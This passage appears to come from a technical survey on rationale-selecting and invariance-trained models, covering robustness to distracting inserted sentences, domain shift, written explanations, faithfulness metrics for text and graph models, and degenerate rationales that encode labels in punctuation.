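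The added text never changes the correct answer. Random words or an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia lowered scores by only one or two points, but sentences that resemble the evidence lowered them far more. For the claim that Jennifer Lopez was married, the added sentence was "Jason Bourne was unmarried", and a positive beer review might get "The tea looks horrible". The table gives scores before and after this stronger attack, averaged over inserting the sentence at the beginning and at the end.

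| Task | Full text | VIB | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 |
| MultiRC | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 63.3 |
| SQuAD (F1) | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 45.5 |
| Beer | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 |
| Hotel | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 |

The rationale models lost fewer points than the full-text model on every task except hotel reviews, and Chen and colleagues conclude that rationales show promise for robustness. But the rationale models started lower on most tasks. After the attack, they scored higher than the full-text model in only five of the ten comparisons, and two of those leads were under one point. They clearly succeeded only on beer reviews, where the full-text model fell below the 68.9% it would get by always guessing the more common label.

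The hotel result depended on the wording of the attack. When the added sentence called a car "dirty" or "clean", VIB's selector picked the adjective 98.5% of the time, presumably because these words describe rooms in the training reviews. With "old" and "new", it did so half the time. In the beer reviews, it picked "horrible" or "fabulous" only 20.5% of the time. The position of the sentence also mattered on SQuAD, where VIB's score fell from 77.1 to 72.1 when the sentence came last and to 40.9 when it came first.

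On FEVER, with the distracting sentence at the beginning, VIB was right in 91.1% of cases where it selected the true evidence and left out the distraction. Its accuracy was 83.3% when it selected both and 73.6% when it selected only the distraction. The three groups contain different passages, so some of the gap may reflect differences in difficulty, but leaving out the distraction evidently helps.

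Training the selector on human-marked evidence did not make it better at avoiding distracting text. VIB's selector included the distracting sentence in 58.7% of MultiRC passages with this training, compared with 35.8% without it. The model's score also dropped more under attack on all three tasks that had markings, mostly because the markings had raised its score on familiar text. Its scores after the attack were within 1.2 points of ordinary VIB's.

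Augmented rationale training worked better. Chen and colleagues inserted two random Wikipedia sentences into each training passage and penalized the selector for choosing them. On FEVER, the version of VIB trained on human markings then lost 3.9 points of accuracy under attack instead of 8.8, a gain of 4.9 points. Ordinary VIB's accuracy under attack rose from 82.6% to 87.0%, and the share of passages in which it selected the evidence but not the distraction rose from 31.8% to 65.4%. A full-text model that learned to mark evidence as a side task gained only 1.6 points from the same training, because its predictor still read the irrelevant sentences.

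These attacks differ from the shifts that invariance is meant to handle, because the distracting sentences did not appear in training and no model had learned to rely on them as a spurious feature. The scores also measure only predictions. In *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024) found inserted text that changed the selected rationale but left most predictions unchanged. Training for robust predictions did not significantly reduce the problem.

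### Moving to another kind of review

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, tested a more natural shift. They used two groups of three review datasets. The first contained film-review sentences (SST), full film reviews (IMDB) and Yelp reviews, and the second contained Amazon reviews of digital music, pantry goods and musical instruments. They trained models on each dataset and tested them, without retraining, on the other two in its group, which gave 12 combinations of training data and new test data.

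They tested two kinds of rationale model against models that read the full text. They compared HardKuma, which uses the random variables from *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, with a recurrent network. They compared FRESH, Jain and colleagues' method of training the predictor separately on the highest-scoring words, with BERT. HardKuma's F1 for the labels was not significantly different from the full-text model's in 9 of the 12 combinations. For FRESH this was true in 5 of 12, and only with the two best ways of scoring words.

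When the models were trained on IMDB and tested on Yelp, HardKuma scored 47.2 and the full-text model 41.0. This difference is large, but it was not significant over five runs. Averages over all the published scores give a clearer picture. For FRESH, the table uses attention weights scaled by their gradients, the best scoring method overall.

| Average F1 | Familiar data: full text | Familiar data: rationale | New data: full text | New data: rationale |
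|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardKuma | 78.0 | 75.4 | 63.0 | 60.8 |
| FRESH | 81.7 | 78.8 | 75.3 | 69.9 |

HardKuma trails the full-text model by 2.6 points on familiar data and 2.2 on new data. FRESH's gap grows from 2.9 to 5.4 points, mainly because it scored 59.3 when trained on Yelp and tested on SST, compared with 86.8 for the full-text model. Without that pair of datasets, its gap on new data is 3.4 points. Chrysostomou and Aletras conclude that rationale models are usable in new domains with little loss of accuracy. That is a reasonable reading, but the results contain no evidence that selection itself makes a model more robust.

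The selectors' choices also depended on their training data. HardKuma kept 56.8% of each SST sentence when trained on SST, but only 14.1% when trained on Yelp. Chrysostomou and Aletras examined examples from a full-text model and found that the important words were often typical of the training domain. In a pantry review, the important word was "delicious" for the model trained on pantry goods, but "good" and "would recommend" were important for models trained on music products.

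Chrysostomou and Aletras also warn against trusting the usual faithfulness scores of post-hoc explanations in a new domain. Sufficiency measures how well the prediction holds when only the highlighted words remain, and comprehensiveness measures how necessary those words are by removing them. Both scores often rose on new data, but so did those of randomly chosen words, so a higher score alone doesn't show that the explanations are better. For a model trained on Yelp, the sufficiency of words chosen by scaled attention rose from 0.32 on Yelp to 0.45 on SST, while that of random words rose from 0.23 to 0.41. The advantage over random words therefore shrank from 0.09 to 0.04. They recommend always reporting the random baseline.

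### Does an invariant rationale help more?

A clean test would compare three models on the same shifted data: one that reads the full text, one that selects a rationale by MMI, and one that selects it under the invariance condition. The networks and rationale lengths would have to match, and researchers would need to choose the settings without information about the shift.

The main experiments with InvRat on text each lack part of this design. The test with planted punctuation didn't include a full-text model, and its validation data revealed which feature would fail. In the study of toxic tweets, Chuang and colleagues compared InvRat with an ordinary classifier but not with an MMI selector, so the benefit of selecting words can't be separated from the benefit of invariance.

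Zhang and colleagues come closer to answering this question with a simulation that has three features, two of which form the true rationale. Those two predicted the label as well as all three did on familiar data, and better than any other set of features on shifted data. Because only the choice of features varied, the result supports the idea that leaving out a spurious feature helps. But the researchers knew the right pair in advance, so the simulation does not test whether training under the invariance condition would find it.

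*ER-TEST* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) also suggests that the choice of words matters. It studies models that train on the full text but are pushed to focus on the words that people marked as evidence. Across two tasks and six datasets, this had little effect on familiar data but could bring large gains on new data. By contrast, markings had a weak effect in Chen and colleagues' experiments, where the new data contained sentences written to imitate the evidence. Neither result shows how an invariant rationale would compare with a marked one.

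### When the explanation is written out

Language models can also explain a prediction in their own words, which researchers call self-rationalization. Unlike a selected rationale, a written explanation does not restrict what the model reads, so results for one may not apply to the other.

In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) trained six language models with 140 to 774 million parameters, either on labels alone or on labels followed by human-written explanations. One task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The training data for this task contain many spurious features, such as the words "sleeping" and "nobody", which often appear in contradictions. The researchers tested the models on cases where such words point to the wrong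 label, and on two datasets that experts had designed to expose shortcuts.

Explanations tended to help when there was little training data. For the larger version of the model BART, trained on 1,000 examples, they raised accuracy on the misleading cases by 2.0 points from 73.8%. Explanations shuffled among the examples lowered it by 2.5 points, so the benefit depended on the content of the explanations. With more training data, explanations tended to make models less robust, although robustness fell less in larger models than in smaller ones of the same family.

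Results were more mixed on the second task, answering commonsense questions. With the same version of BART and 1,000 examples, explanations of why the right answer was right raised accuracy on the misleading cases by 2.2 points, while explanations of why the other answers were wrong lowered it by 3.7 points.

In all these experiments, the model wrote the label before the explanation, so the explanation could not influence the prediction. Any benefit had to come from what the model learned in training. *PINTO* (2022) instead gives a written rationale to a second model, which makes the prediction. Adding the rationale did not always help, because the second model might not use it properly. Extra training that made its predictions depend more on the rationale improved accuracy on datasets it had not trained on. A selector creates this dependence by withholding the other words.

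Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger evaluation in *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*. They trained about 700 versions of two models, T5-Large and OLMo-7B, to write a label and an explanation, and tested them on 19 new datasets covering natural language inference, fact-checking and the detection of false statements in summaries. The OLMo version with the best labels had an average F1 of 63.2 after training on only 128 examples per class. Explanations got worse as the texts got longer. Those from a T5 version trained on all the available examples had an average automatic quality score of 44.4 out of 100 on inference, 28.9 on fact-checking and 19.6 on summaries.

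Yang and colleagues also report that models with more accurate labels tend to write better explanations. Part of this link comes from the scoring method, which judges each explanation against the correct label, so an explanation of a wrong prediction will rarely score well. The score also predicts human approval, so it measures plausibility, not faithfulness. All the models they compared write explanations, so the results do not show whether writing them made the labels more accurate.

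### The same logic in different words

The 2026 method Invariant Gradient Alignment (IGA) brings environments to models that write out their reasoning. Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, use it to train a smaller model, LLaMA-2-7B, on solutions written by GPT-4.5. They create the environments by rewriting problems:

1. GPT-4.5 reduces a problem to a graph of its logical steps, without the subject matter.
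2. It writes four problems with that graph, one each in mathematics, medicine, law and science, and solves them step by step. After filtering, this produced 39,000 groups of four.
3. During training, the method computes a separate gradient for each of the four versions. The gradient shows how to change each weight of the model to reduce the loss.
4. For each weight, it averages the four gradients and multiplies the average by exp(−τV), where V is their variance and τ is 0.5.
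5. It compresses the result to fit the small set of added weights that the method trains, while the original weights stay fixed.

If the four gradients for one weight are all 1, their variance is 0 and the update keeps its full size of 1. If they are 3, 1, 1 and −1, the average is still 1, but the variance is 2, so the update is multiplied by exp(−1) and shrinks to about 0.37. The idea is that the logic of a problem should change the weights in the same way in every subject, while the effect of shortcuts specific to medicine or law should vary between subjects.

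The table gives accuracy on the shifted versions of four reasoning benchmarks. Pareto gradient surgery is a rival method that looks for a compromise between conflicting gradients.

| Training method | ARB | LogiQA 2.0 | ReClor | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.1 | 61.2 | 70.3 | 58.4 |
| Invariant risk minimization | 69.1 | 64.3 | 72.7 | 60.8 |
| Pareto gradient surgery | 73.2 | 69.3 | 76.5 | 65.8 |
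| IGA with unrelated problems in each group | 73.6 | 69.0 | 76.3 | – |
| IGA without the factor in step 4 | 75.1 | 70.4 | 78.4 | – |
| IGA | 79.4 | 74.8 | 82.1 | 71.6 |

IGA beat ordinary fine-tuning by 11.8 to 14.3 points. Removing the factor that shrinks conflicting updates lowered accuracy by about 4 points, so most of the gain came from something else. The rewritten problems alone cannot explain the rest, because ordinary fine-tuning used them too. When the environments were badly chosen, with unrelated problems in each group, accuracy was lower than without the factor. Differences in logic, as well as subject, then made the gradients conflict.

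Some of the subjects tested were not new to the model. The ARB and MATH tests exclude certain subjects from their own training data (law and biology for ARB, geometry for MATH), but the rewritten problems cover all three. When Cheng and colleagues allowed versions of the same problem in both the training and test data, accuracy rose by another 10 points. Similar logic in the training data can therefore raise scores a great deal even when the wording differs.

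The variance of the model's internal representation across the four versions of a problem was 0.031 for IGA, 0.089 for Pareto gradient surgery and 0.142 for ordinary fine-tuning. This suggests that IGA's representations depend less on the subject, but it does not test whether the written solution shows how the model reached its answer. IGA reduces weight updates and never removes words from the input, so the model can still use parts of a problem that its solution never mentions.

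## Are invariant explanations more faithful to the model?

A model can predict well on new data and still give a misleading explanation of its predictions. Chang and colleagues tested InvRat's rationales only for plausibility. A faithfulness test changes the input and observes how the model responds. If a rationale shows what the model used, changing the rest of the input should leave the prediction unchanged (sufficiency), and changing the rationale should alter it (necessity). Most such tests of models trained for invariance use graph data.

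### Measuring sufficiency and necessity

For text, DeYoung and colleagues compute two scores from s, the probability of the class that the model predicts for the whole text:

sufficiency = s(whole text) − s(rationale alone)

comprehensiveness = s(whole text) − s(text without the rationale)

A faithful rationale should have a low sufficiency score and a high comprehensiveness score, but the two can rank rationales in opposite orders. Suppose a review calls a beer's smell "not bad" and ends with "very funky and earthy", and the model predicts a positive score with probability 0.95. The probability falls to 0.90 if we keep only the ending and to 0.85 if we delete it. It falls to 0.50 if we keep only "not". Deleting "not" also lowers it to 0.50, because the review then calls the smell bad. The ending is better by sufficiency (0.05 against 0.45), while "not" is better by comprehensiveness (0.45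 against 0.10).

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that such reversals can occur between these two scores, and between each of them and a third common measure. They argue that the general idea of faithfulness leaves open what an explanation claims about the model, which changes to the input test that claim, and how to combine the results. Evaluators therefore have to justify these choices by the explanation's purpose.

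Testing only the predictor would always give a method like InvRat a sufficiency score of zero, because the predictor never receives the text outside the rationale. Running the whole model again on the changed input makes the test informative, because the selector may then choose a different rationale.

Azzolin and colleagues test whole models in this way on graphs. Let Z be the rationale, and let Δ be the distance between the model's label probabilities before and after a change to the graph. Then

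Suf(Z) = exp(−average Δ when the complement changes and Z stays the same)

Nec(Z) = 1 − exp(−average Δ when Z changes and the complement stays the same)

Faith(Z) = 2 × Suf(Z) × Nec(Z) / (Suf(Z) + Nec(Z))

Higher is better for sufficiency, necessity and faithfulness. In the experiments, Δ is the sum of the absolute differences between the label probabilities before and after a change. Suppose a model with two labels gives the predicted label a probability of 0.9. If changes to the complement lower this to 0.8, Δ is 0.2 and sufficiency is 0.82. If changes to the rationale lower it to 0.7, Δ is 0.4 and necessity is 0.33. Faithfulness is the harmonic mean of the two, 0.47, which is closer to the lower score than an ordinary average would be. A model that always gives the same output has perfect sufficiency but zero necessity, so its faithfulness is zero.

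The scale does not reach 1. Δ can't exceed 2, so necessity can't exceed 0.86 and faithfulness can't exceed 0.93.

### The choice of changes affects the ranking

These averages depend on how the evaluator changes the graph. Azzolin and colleagues compared three models on Motif2, a version of the motif graphs whose test graphs have a new kind of base. Two of the models, LECI and CIGA, are designed to find invariant rationales, while the third, GSAT, limits how much information its edge scores carry about the input graph. One test replaced the complement with that of another graph and also removed random edges, while the other only removed edges from the complement.

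| Sufficiency (out of 100) | LECI | GSAT | CIGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar bases, complement replaced | 81 | 78 | 65 |
| Familiar bases, edges removed | 82 | 84 | 73 |
| New bases, complement replaced | 83 | 76 | 85 |
| New bases, edges removed | 88 | 79 | 86 |

Each model comes first in at least one row. Some of the reordering may be noise, since CIGA's score of 85 has a standard deviation of 9 over five runs, but its rise from 65 on familiar bases to 85 on new ones is less likely to be. On a graph version of the colored digits, LECI came first, GSAT second and CIGA third in all four tests, so the ranking does not always depend on the test.

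A more systematic problem is that common tests of necessity don't penalize a rationale for including irrelevant edges. Suppose only one edge of a rationale matters, and the test deletes each edge with a probability of 30%. The important edge then disappears 30% of the time, whether the rationale has 2 edges or 20. If the test instead deletes exactly one edge, the important one disappears half the time from the small rationale but only 5% of the time from the large one. Azzolin and colleagues therefore delete a fixed number of edges for each dataset. When they enlarged GSAT's rationales from 30% to 90% of the edges, necessity fell from 54 to 34 by this measure, but rose from 18 to 21 when each edge was deleted independently.

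A short, correct rationale can also score zero on faithfulness. In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) give the example of a classifier that checks whether a graph contains any edges. A single edge is enough to justify a positive answer, but if the graph has other edges, removing that one doesn't change the answer. Its necessity is therefore zero, which makes its faithfulness zero too. The same happens with the restaurant review that praises the food twice.

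### Why finding the invariant part is not enough

Researchers usually judge graph models trained for invariance by whether the selector finds the invariant subgraph. Azzolin and colleagues prove that finding this subgraph does not guarantee an invariant prediction. Suppose the selector finds it exactly, so that everything specific to an environment is in the complement. If the rationale is not strictly sufficient, some change to the complement alters the predicted probabilities. Because that change affects only environment-specific content, the prediction is not invariant. In the cow example, the selector might outline the cow perfectly while the prediction still changes when a beach replaces the pasture.

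Strict sufficiency is hard to meet because a single change that affects the prediction violates it, even if no real environment would produce the changed graph. The result matters in practice when the changes resemble differences between real environments.

Azzolin and colleagues also limit how much such failures can affect performance. Let P be the probability that the model gives to the true label. Their theorem states that

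|average P on familiar graphs − average P on new graphs| ≤ k₁(T₁ + T₂) + k₂(F₁ + F₂) + (S₁ + S₂)

where the subscripts 1 and 2 on T, F and S stand for familiar and new graphs:

- T is the average distance between the edges of the selected rationale and those of the true invariant subgraph.
- F is the same distance for the features of the nodes, such as the type of each atom.
- S is the average change in the label's probability when the complement changes, so it is zero for a perfectly sufficient rationale.
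- k₁ and k₂ limit how much the prediction can change for a given change in edges or features.

The proof starts from the prediction that the model would make from the true invariant subgraph alone, which is the same for familiar and new graphs. The terms with T and F limit the distance between that prediction and the prediction from the selected rationale. S limits the distance between the prediction from the rationale and the prediction from the whole graph. Adding these distances for familiar and new graphs gives the bound.

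For example, suppose the selector is perfect, so T and F are zero. If changing the complement alters the label's probability by 0.05 on familiar graphs and 0.15 on new ones, the average probabilities can differ by at most 0.20.

A model with a small gap can still be inaccurate, because it could be equally poor on familiar and new graphs. The proof also averages over the same mix of invariant subgraphs in both sets. If houses are harder to classify than cycles and become more common in the new data, the averages can differ even when every term on the right is zero.

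In their experiments, the gap was smaller for models whose rationales were more faithful and closer to the true subgraph. The correlation between the gap and the combined score was −0.83, or −0.74 when they used accuracy instead of probability. But both correlations are based on nine points, from three models on three datasets of motif graphs. Even if the points were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the −0.83 correlation would run from about −0.96 to −0.37. The combined score adds faithfulness to agreement with the true subgraph, so the correlation does not show how much faithfulness contributes.

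### How the complement influences the prediction

Self-explaining graph models had already failed tests of faithfulness before this work on invariance. In *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023), Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues compared the explanations of four such models with random subgraphs of the same size. In 15 of 42 comparisons, the random subgraphs were at least as faithful. One model classified every graph in a synthetic dataset correctly, but its explanations scored 0.01 for necessity, compared with 0.50 for random subgraphs.

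Azzolin and colleagues identify four ways in which information from the complement can leak into the prediction:

- The selector computes a vector for each node from the surrounding graph. If the predictor receives these vectors instead of the original features, they already contain information about the complement.
- Many selectors give unimportant edges a low weight instead of removing them, so the predictor still receives a weak signal from the complement.
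- The predictor may combine the vectors of all nodes at the end, including those outside the rationale.
- Some networks add a virtual node connected to every other node, which carries information between the rationale and the complement.

InvRat avoids these leaks on text because its predictor receives the original words of the rationale and zeros for the rest.

To address the listed leaks, Azzolin and colleagues gave the predictor the original features, rounded the edge weights to zero or one, weighted each node by its importance in the final step, and removed the virtual nodes. The weighting only reduces the third leak, since a node with a low weight still counts a little. The table gives each model's accuracy and faithfulness on new data before and after all the repairs it needed.

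| Dataset | Measure | LECI | CIGA | GSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif2 | Accuracy | 85 → 79 | 46 → 47 | 75 → 64 |
| | Faithfulness | 58 → 55 | 38 → 39 | 58 → 47 |
| CMNIST (colored digits) | Accuracy | 26 → 75 | 23 → 23 | 25 → 17 |
| | Faithfulness | 48 → 61 | 36 → 50 | 48 → 51 |
| LBAPcore (molecules) | Accuracy | 71 → 59 | 69 → 66 | 70 → 70 |
| | Faithfulness | 43 → 21 | 33 → 23 | 40 → 38 |
| SST2 (film reviews) | Accuracy | 83 → 81 | 76 → 76 | 79 → 80 |
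| | Faithfulness | 26 → 16 | 18 → 15 | 22 → 17 |

LECI improved much on CMNIST, and each repair also helped when applied alone. Accuracy rose from 26% to 58% with the weighted final step, to 46% without the virtual node, and to 34% with rounded edge weights. But the table shows no other large gain in accuracy. With all the repairs, faithfulness rose in 4 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset and fell in the other 8.

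The harm was most consistent on LBAPcore and SST2, where the useful evidence may not all fit in a small subgraph. An ordinary graph network without invariance training scored 69.7 on LBAPcore and 79.7 on SST2, about as well as the original models. LECI and GSAT also gave nearly the same weight to every edge in these datasets, so they had not found a small rationale. Forcing such a model to rely on part of the graph can make it discard useful information. In SST2, a language model had computed each word's features from the whole sentence, so even the original features contain information about the complement.

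A single repair could also move accuracy and faithfulness in opposite directions. On Motif2, the weighted final step raised GSAT's faithfulness from 58 to 60 but lowered its accuracy from 75% to 59%. GSAT's rationales overlapped poorly with the true motifs, so relying on them more made its predictions worse. Rounding the edge weights raised accuracy to 86% but lowered faithfulness to 42.

### Rationales that change on a second run

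Closing the leaks does not guarantee that the rationale is sufficient, because the selector still processes the whole graph. A change to the complement can make the selector choose a different rationale, which can change the prediction.

Three papers by Wenxin Tai and others examine how stable these selections are. Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found in *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* that copies of a model trained from different random starting points give inconsistent explanations. They attribute this to weak limits on explanation length, which let in irrelevant edges.

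Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, ran a trained model again on its own explanation. The second explanation often differed from the first, mostly in edges that were irrelevant to the true answer. They then trained the model further with a penalty on these differences, which reduced them and, they report, improved the explanations. They argue that a faithful explanation should lead to the same selection again. This is plausible but not logically necessary, since two different rationales can produce the same prediction.

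A follow-up paper, *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), attributes the changes to the fact that an edge's score in a graph network depends partly on the surrounding edges, which have different weights in the second run. Its remedy, Self-Denoising, needs no retraining. It multiplies each edge's first score by (1 − ηd), where d is the size of the change between the two runs and η sets the strength of the correction. With η = 1, an edge whose score falls from 0.8 to 0.3 ends up at 0.4, while an edge that stays at 0.7 keeps its score and now ranks higher.

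Self-Denoising brought the edge scores closer to the ground truth in all 16 combinations of model and dataset, but the results for sufficiency were mixed. For the GAT model, on molecules labeled by whether they cause mutations, agreement with the ground truth rose from 91.7 to 93.1, but the sufficiency error also rose, from 0.4 to 1.2.

### Does invariance training make rationales more faithful?

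Azzolin and colleagues prove that a model with a perfect selector cannot make invariant predictions unless its rationales are sufficient, so faithfulness is a requirement for invariance. Their theorems do not settle whether invariant explanations are more faithful, because they do not show that training under an invariance penalty makes rationales sufficient, and they do not cover necessity. For example, a model that gives every graph the same label makes perfectly invariant predictions, but nothing in its rationales is necessary.

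A direct test would be to train the same selector and predictor with and without an invariance term, then measure the sufficiency and necessity of the rationales. No published experiment on text or graphs appears to do this. LECI, CIGA and GSAT differ in too many ways for a comparison of their scores to isolate the effect of invariance. For text, Zhang, Wu and colleagues measured how the prediction changes when a single selected word is removed, which tests necessity but not sufficiency.

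Tai and colleagues' experiments with Self-Denoising provide a partial comparison between GAT and another model, CAL, which they describe as having the same basic design but different training losses. GAT is trained only to predict correctly. CAL's training also discourages the complement from predicting the label and swaps complements between graphs, much as GREA does. Before Self-Denoising was applied, CAL had a higher sufficiency error than GAT on both the benzene data (5.0 against 2.1) and the mutation data (2.1 against 0.4). But CAL's results varied widely between runs, and GAT's rationales for the mutation data contained about 89% of the graph, which makes sufficiency easy to achieve. The experiments also did not measure necessity.

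Other work uses invariance or explanations for different purposes. *Locally Invariant Explanations* (Dhurandhar, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) applies the principle of invariant risk minimization to post-hoc explanations to keep them stable across similar examples, without changing the model. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Betala and Agarwal, 2026) starts from known or extracted explanations and trains a model to respond less to nodes outside them. Models guided by the known causes performed 0.01% to 10.6% better on new data than an ordinary model, but these figures are optimistic because each is the largest gain among several test sets. The guided models were also highly faithful, but their training directly penalized responses to irrelevant nodes, so this result doesn't show whether an invariance term improves faithfulness.

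The closest controlled experiment involves no rationales at all. Dong and Qin (2026), in *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms*, trained networks to find a graph's minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of edges that connects all its points. They kept the network and the number of training steps the same and varied only the training objective. The advantage of this task is that mathematics determines which changes should matter:

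- Attaching a second graph by one edge never changes which of the original edges belong to the tree.
- Attaching it by two edges creates a new loop, which can push one original edge out of the tree. Dong and Qin kept only cases where this happened.
- Lowering the cost of an unused edge far enough brings it into the tree in place of another edge, without attaching anything.

Ignoring the irrelevant attachment resembles sufficiency, and responding to the other two changes resembles necessity. The invariance penalty discouraged the network from changing its predictions when a graph was attached by one edge. The table gives averages over three runs.

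| Training | Wrongly responds to irrelevant attachment (%) | Responds to relevant attachment (%) | Responds to relevant cost change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.91 | 97.6 | 99.5 |
| Extra examples with irrelevant attachments | 0.94 | 76.9 | 99.6 |
| Extra examples and invariance penalty | 0.56 | 68.9 | 99.5 |
| Invariance penalty only | 0.52 | 66.0 | 99.5 |

Invariance training taught the network to ignore irrelevant attachments, but also many relevant ones. Accuracy on unchanged graphs and the response to cost changes both stayed almost the same, so an evaluator who checked only those would have missed the weaker response to relevant attachments. In a second type of network, the strongest penalty reduced wrong responses only from 8.3% to 7.3%, while the response to relevant attachments fell from 82.5% to 64.4%.

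This task can be solved without the trade-off. Dong and Qin also ran the ordinarily trained network separately on each block of the graph (a piece that stays connected when any single point is removed). Attaching something by one edge leaves the original blocks unchanged, so it cannot affect their predictions. Run this way, the network made no wrong responses and still responded to 98.1% of the relevant attachments. This method requires knowing in advance how to divide the input into independent parts, which is possible for spanning trees but not for a beer review.

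## Can a rationale be invariant and still explain nothing?

The selector reads the whole input, so it can predict the label and encode it in its choice of words, even if the meaning of those words has no connection to the label. Such a selection, called a degenerate rationale, can be short, give accurate predictions and have the same relation to the label in every environment.

### Green for negative, violet for positive

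Azzolin, Teso and colleagues give a simple example in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (2026). Each graph contains a random mix of red and blue nodes, plus one isolated green node and one isolated violet node. The label is positive if blue nodes outnumber red ones. Suppose the selector compares the two counts, then picks the violet node if blue is ahead and the green node otherwise. The predictor only has to learn that violet means positive and green means negative.

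Every prediction is correct, but the rationale is a node that occurs in every graph, so it is unrelated to the label. A model with the two colors swapped would be just as accurate, so two perfect models can give opposite explanations of the same graph. Each explanation correctly shows the predictor's only input without showing that the model as a whole compared red with blue.

Azzolin and colleagues prove that such rationales can reach the lowest possible loss in five graph methods. The proof assumes that the graph determines the label, that the selector's scores are all-or-nothing, and that every graph contains one meaningless node for each class. Length penalties can favor the degenerate solution, since one violet node incurs a smaller penalty than the dozens of red and blue nodes that decide the label. One of the five methods, CAL, also swaps complements between graphs and trains a classifier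 to treat the complement as uninformative. That classifier can succeed by ignoring its input, so the red and blue nodes left in the complement add nothing to the loss.

### Full stops, commas and blanks

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* described the problem in 2019 and called it degeneration. In its toy example, the selector keeps the first word of a text for one label and the last word for the other. In its other example, the selector highlights full stops in positive texts and commas in negative ones.

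In the paper's experiments, the problem got worse when the selector also received the label that a classifier had predicted from the full text. With 10% of the words selected, accuracy on the appearance of beers rose from 82.1% to 87.1%, close to the 87.6% of a full-text classifier. But the share of selected words that annotators had also marked fell from 86.1% to 68.4%. For a review that compared the beer to swamp water, the selector chose ". looks", "no" and "no". Adding the third network, which predicts the label from the unselected words, brought the share back up to 85.7%, with accuracy at 86.2%.

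In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu and colleagues show a model from ordinary MMI training that correctly predicted a positive appearance score for a murky, honey-colored beer, with one full stop as its entire rationale. They picked the example by hand, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

A selector can also pass information to the predictor by selecting nothing. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) gives the example of ice cream that sells only when the temperature is at least 25°C. If the selector blanks out the temperature on every cold day, the predictor can learn that a blank means no sales. The explanation for cold days then omits the one feature that decided the outcome. The empty rationales that Chuang and colleagues got from InvRat for harmless tweets may have worked the same way.

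### Why the invariance penalty can vanish

This argument uses Chang and colleagues' definitions but is not theirs. If the selector's signal matches every training label, the predictor has no uncertainty left and H(Y|Z) = 0. H(Y|Z, E) can't be larger than H(Y|Z), so it is also zero, and the penalty vanishes for every λ and every division into environments. This is true whether the selector got the labels from the smell sentence, a planted punctuation mark or its memory of the training reviews. Apart from the length terms, InvRat's objective is then zero, its lowest possible value. Selecting the smell sentence in the gueuze example gives an objective of 0.47 bits, so training would favor the full stop over the right sentence.

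The same reasoning applies to DIR, which minimizes the mean and variance of the loss over swapped complements. If the rationale alone signals the label with near certainty, the loss is close to zero with every complement, and so are its mean and variance.

An imperfect signal can incur the penalty, but the size of the penalty depends on the evidence the selector used to choose the token, not on the token itself. Suppose the selector keeps a full stop if the closing summary is favorable and a comma if it is not. The punctuation then gives the predictor the same information as the summary would, and has the same small gap. If the selector bases its choice on the smell sentence instead, the gap is zero, so the punctuation mark satisfies the invariance condition even though it explains nothing.

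The selector can also use signals to get around the length limit. A limit of one sentence stopped it from choosing both the smell sentence and the summary. But a selector that reads both can keep a full stop if both are favorable, a comma if both are unfavorable, and a hyphen if they disagree. This single token gives the predictor as much information about the score as the two sentences together. Like the pair, it has no gap, so it beats the smell sentence at every λ.

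A nearly perfect signal can be selected even if its reliability varies. Suppose positive and negative scores are equally common, and the signal is right in 99% of reviews for one brand and 97% for another. No sentence in the gueuze example is that reliable, so the selector would have to memorize reviews to produce such a signal. The loss is 0.141 bits without the brand and 0.138 with it. This gap is only 0.0038 bits, so the smell sentence has the lower objective only if λ exceeds about 85. The gap can't exceed H(Y|Z), so the maximum possible penalty for a given λ shrinks as the signal becomes more accurate.

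### Correlations that the selector creates

Liu and colleagues point out that this can happen even if the original data contain no spurious correlations. A full stop that occurs in every review can't help predict the score. But suppose the selector happens to keep it in 80% of positive reviews and 20% of negative ones. If the two labels are equally common, 80% of the reviews with a selected full stop are positive. The predictor learns this pattern, and the selector can then lower its loss by making the pattern stronger.

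They conclude that causal methods targeting correlations in the original data don't address the problem. InvRat is a partial exception because it measures its gap on the selected words, but that gap can be zero for the reasons above.

One experiment tested how easily a predictor learns from meaningless words. A selector was trained only to meet the length limits, with no reward for accuracy, and it kept a more or less random tenth of each beer review. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A predictor trained on full reviews scored only about 58% on the same fragments, which suggests that they contained little real evidence.

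The 58% may be an underestimate, since that predictor had not been trained on fragments. The 95% training accuracy also did not carry over to validation reviews. Nothing rewarded this selector for signaling the labels, so the predictor had probably memorized accidental patterns. The experiment therefore shows that high training accuracy is compatible with almost meaningless rationales, though it doesn't demonstrate signaling itself. A selector trained together with such a predictor gets little pressure from training to select better words.

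### Training against an attacker

Liu and colleagues' remedy adds a second selector, which they call the attacker:

1. The selector and predictor train on the true labels as usual.
2. The attacker picks words from each review that make the predictor give the wrong label.
3. The predictor learns to give each label a probability of 0.5 when it receives the attacker's words.

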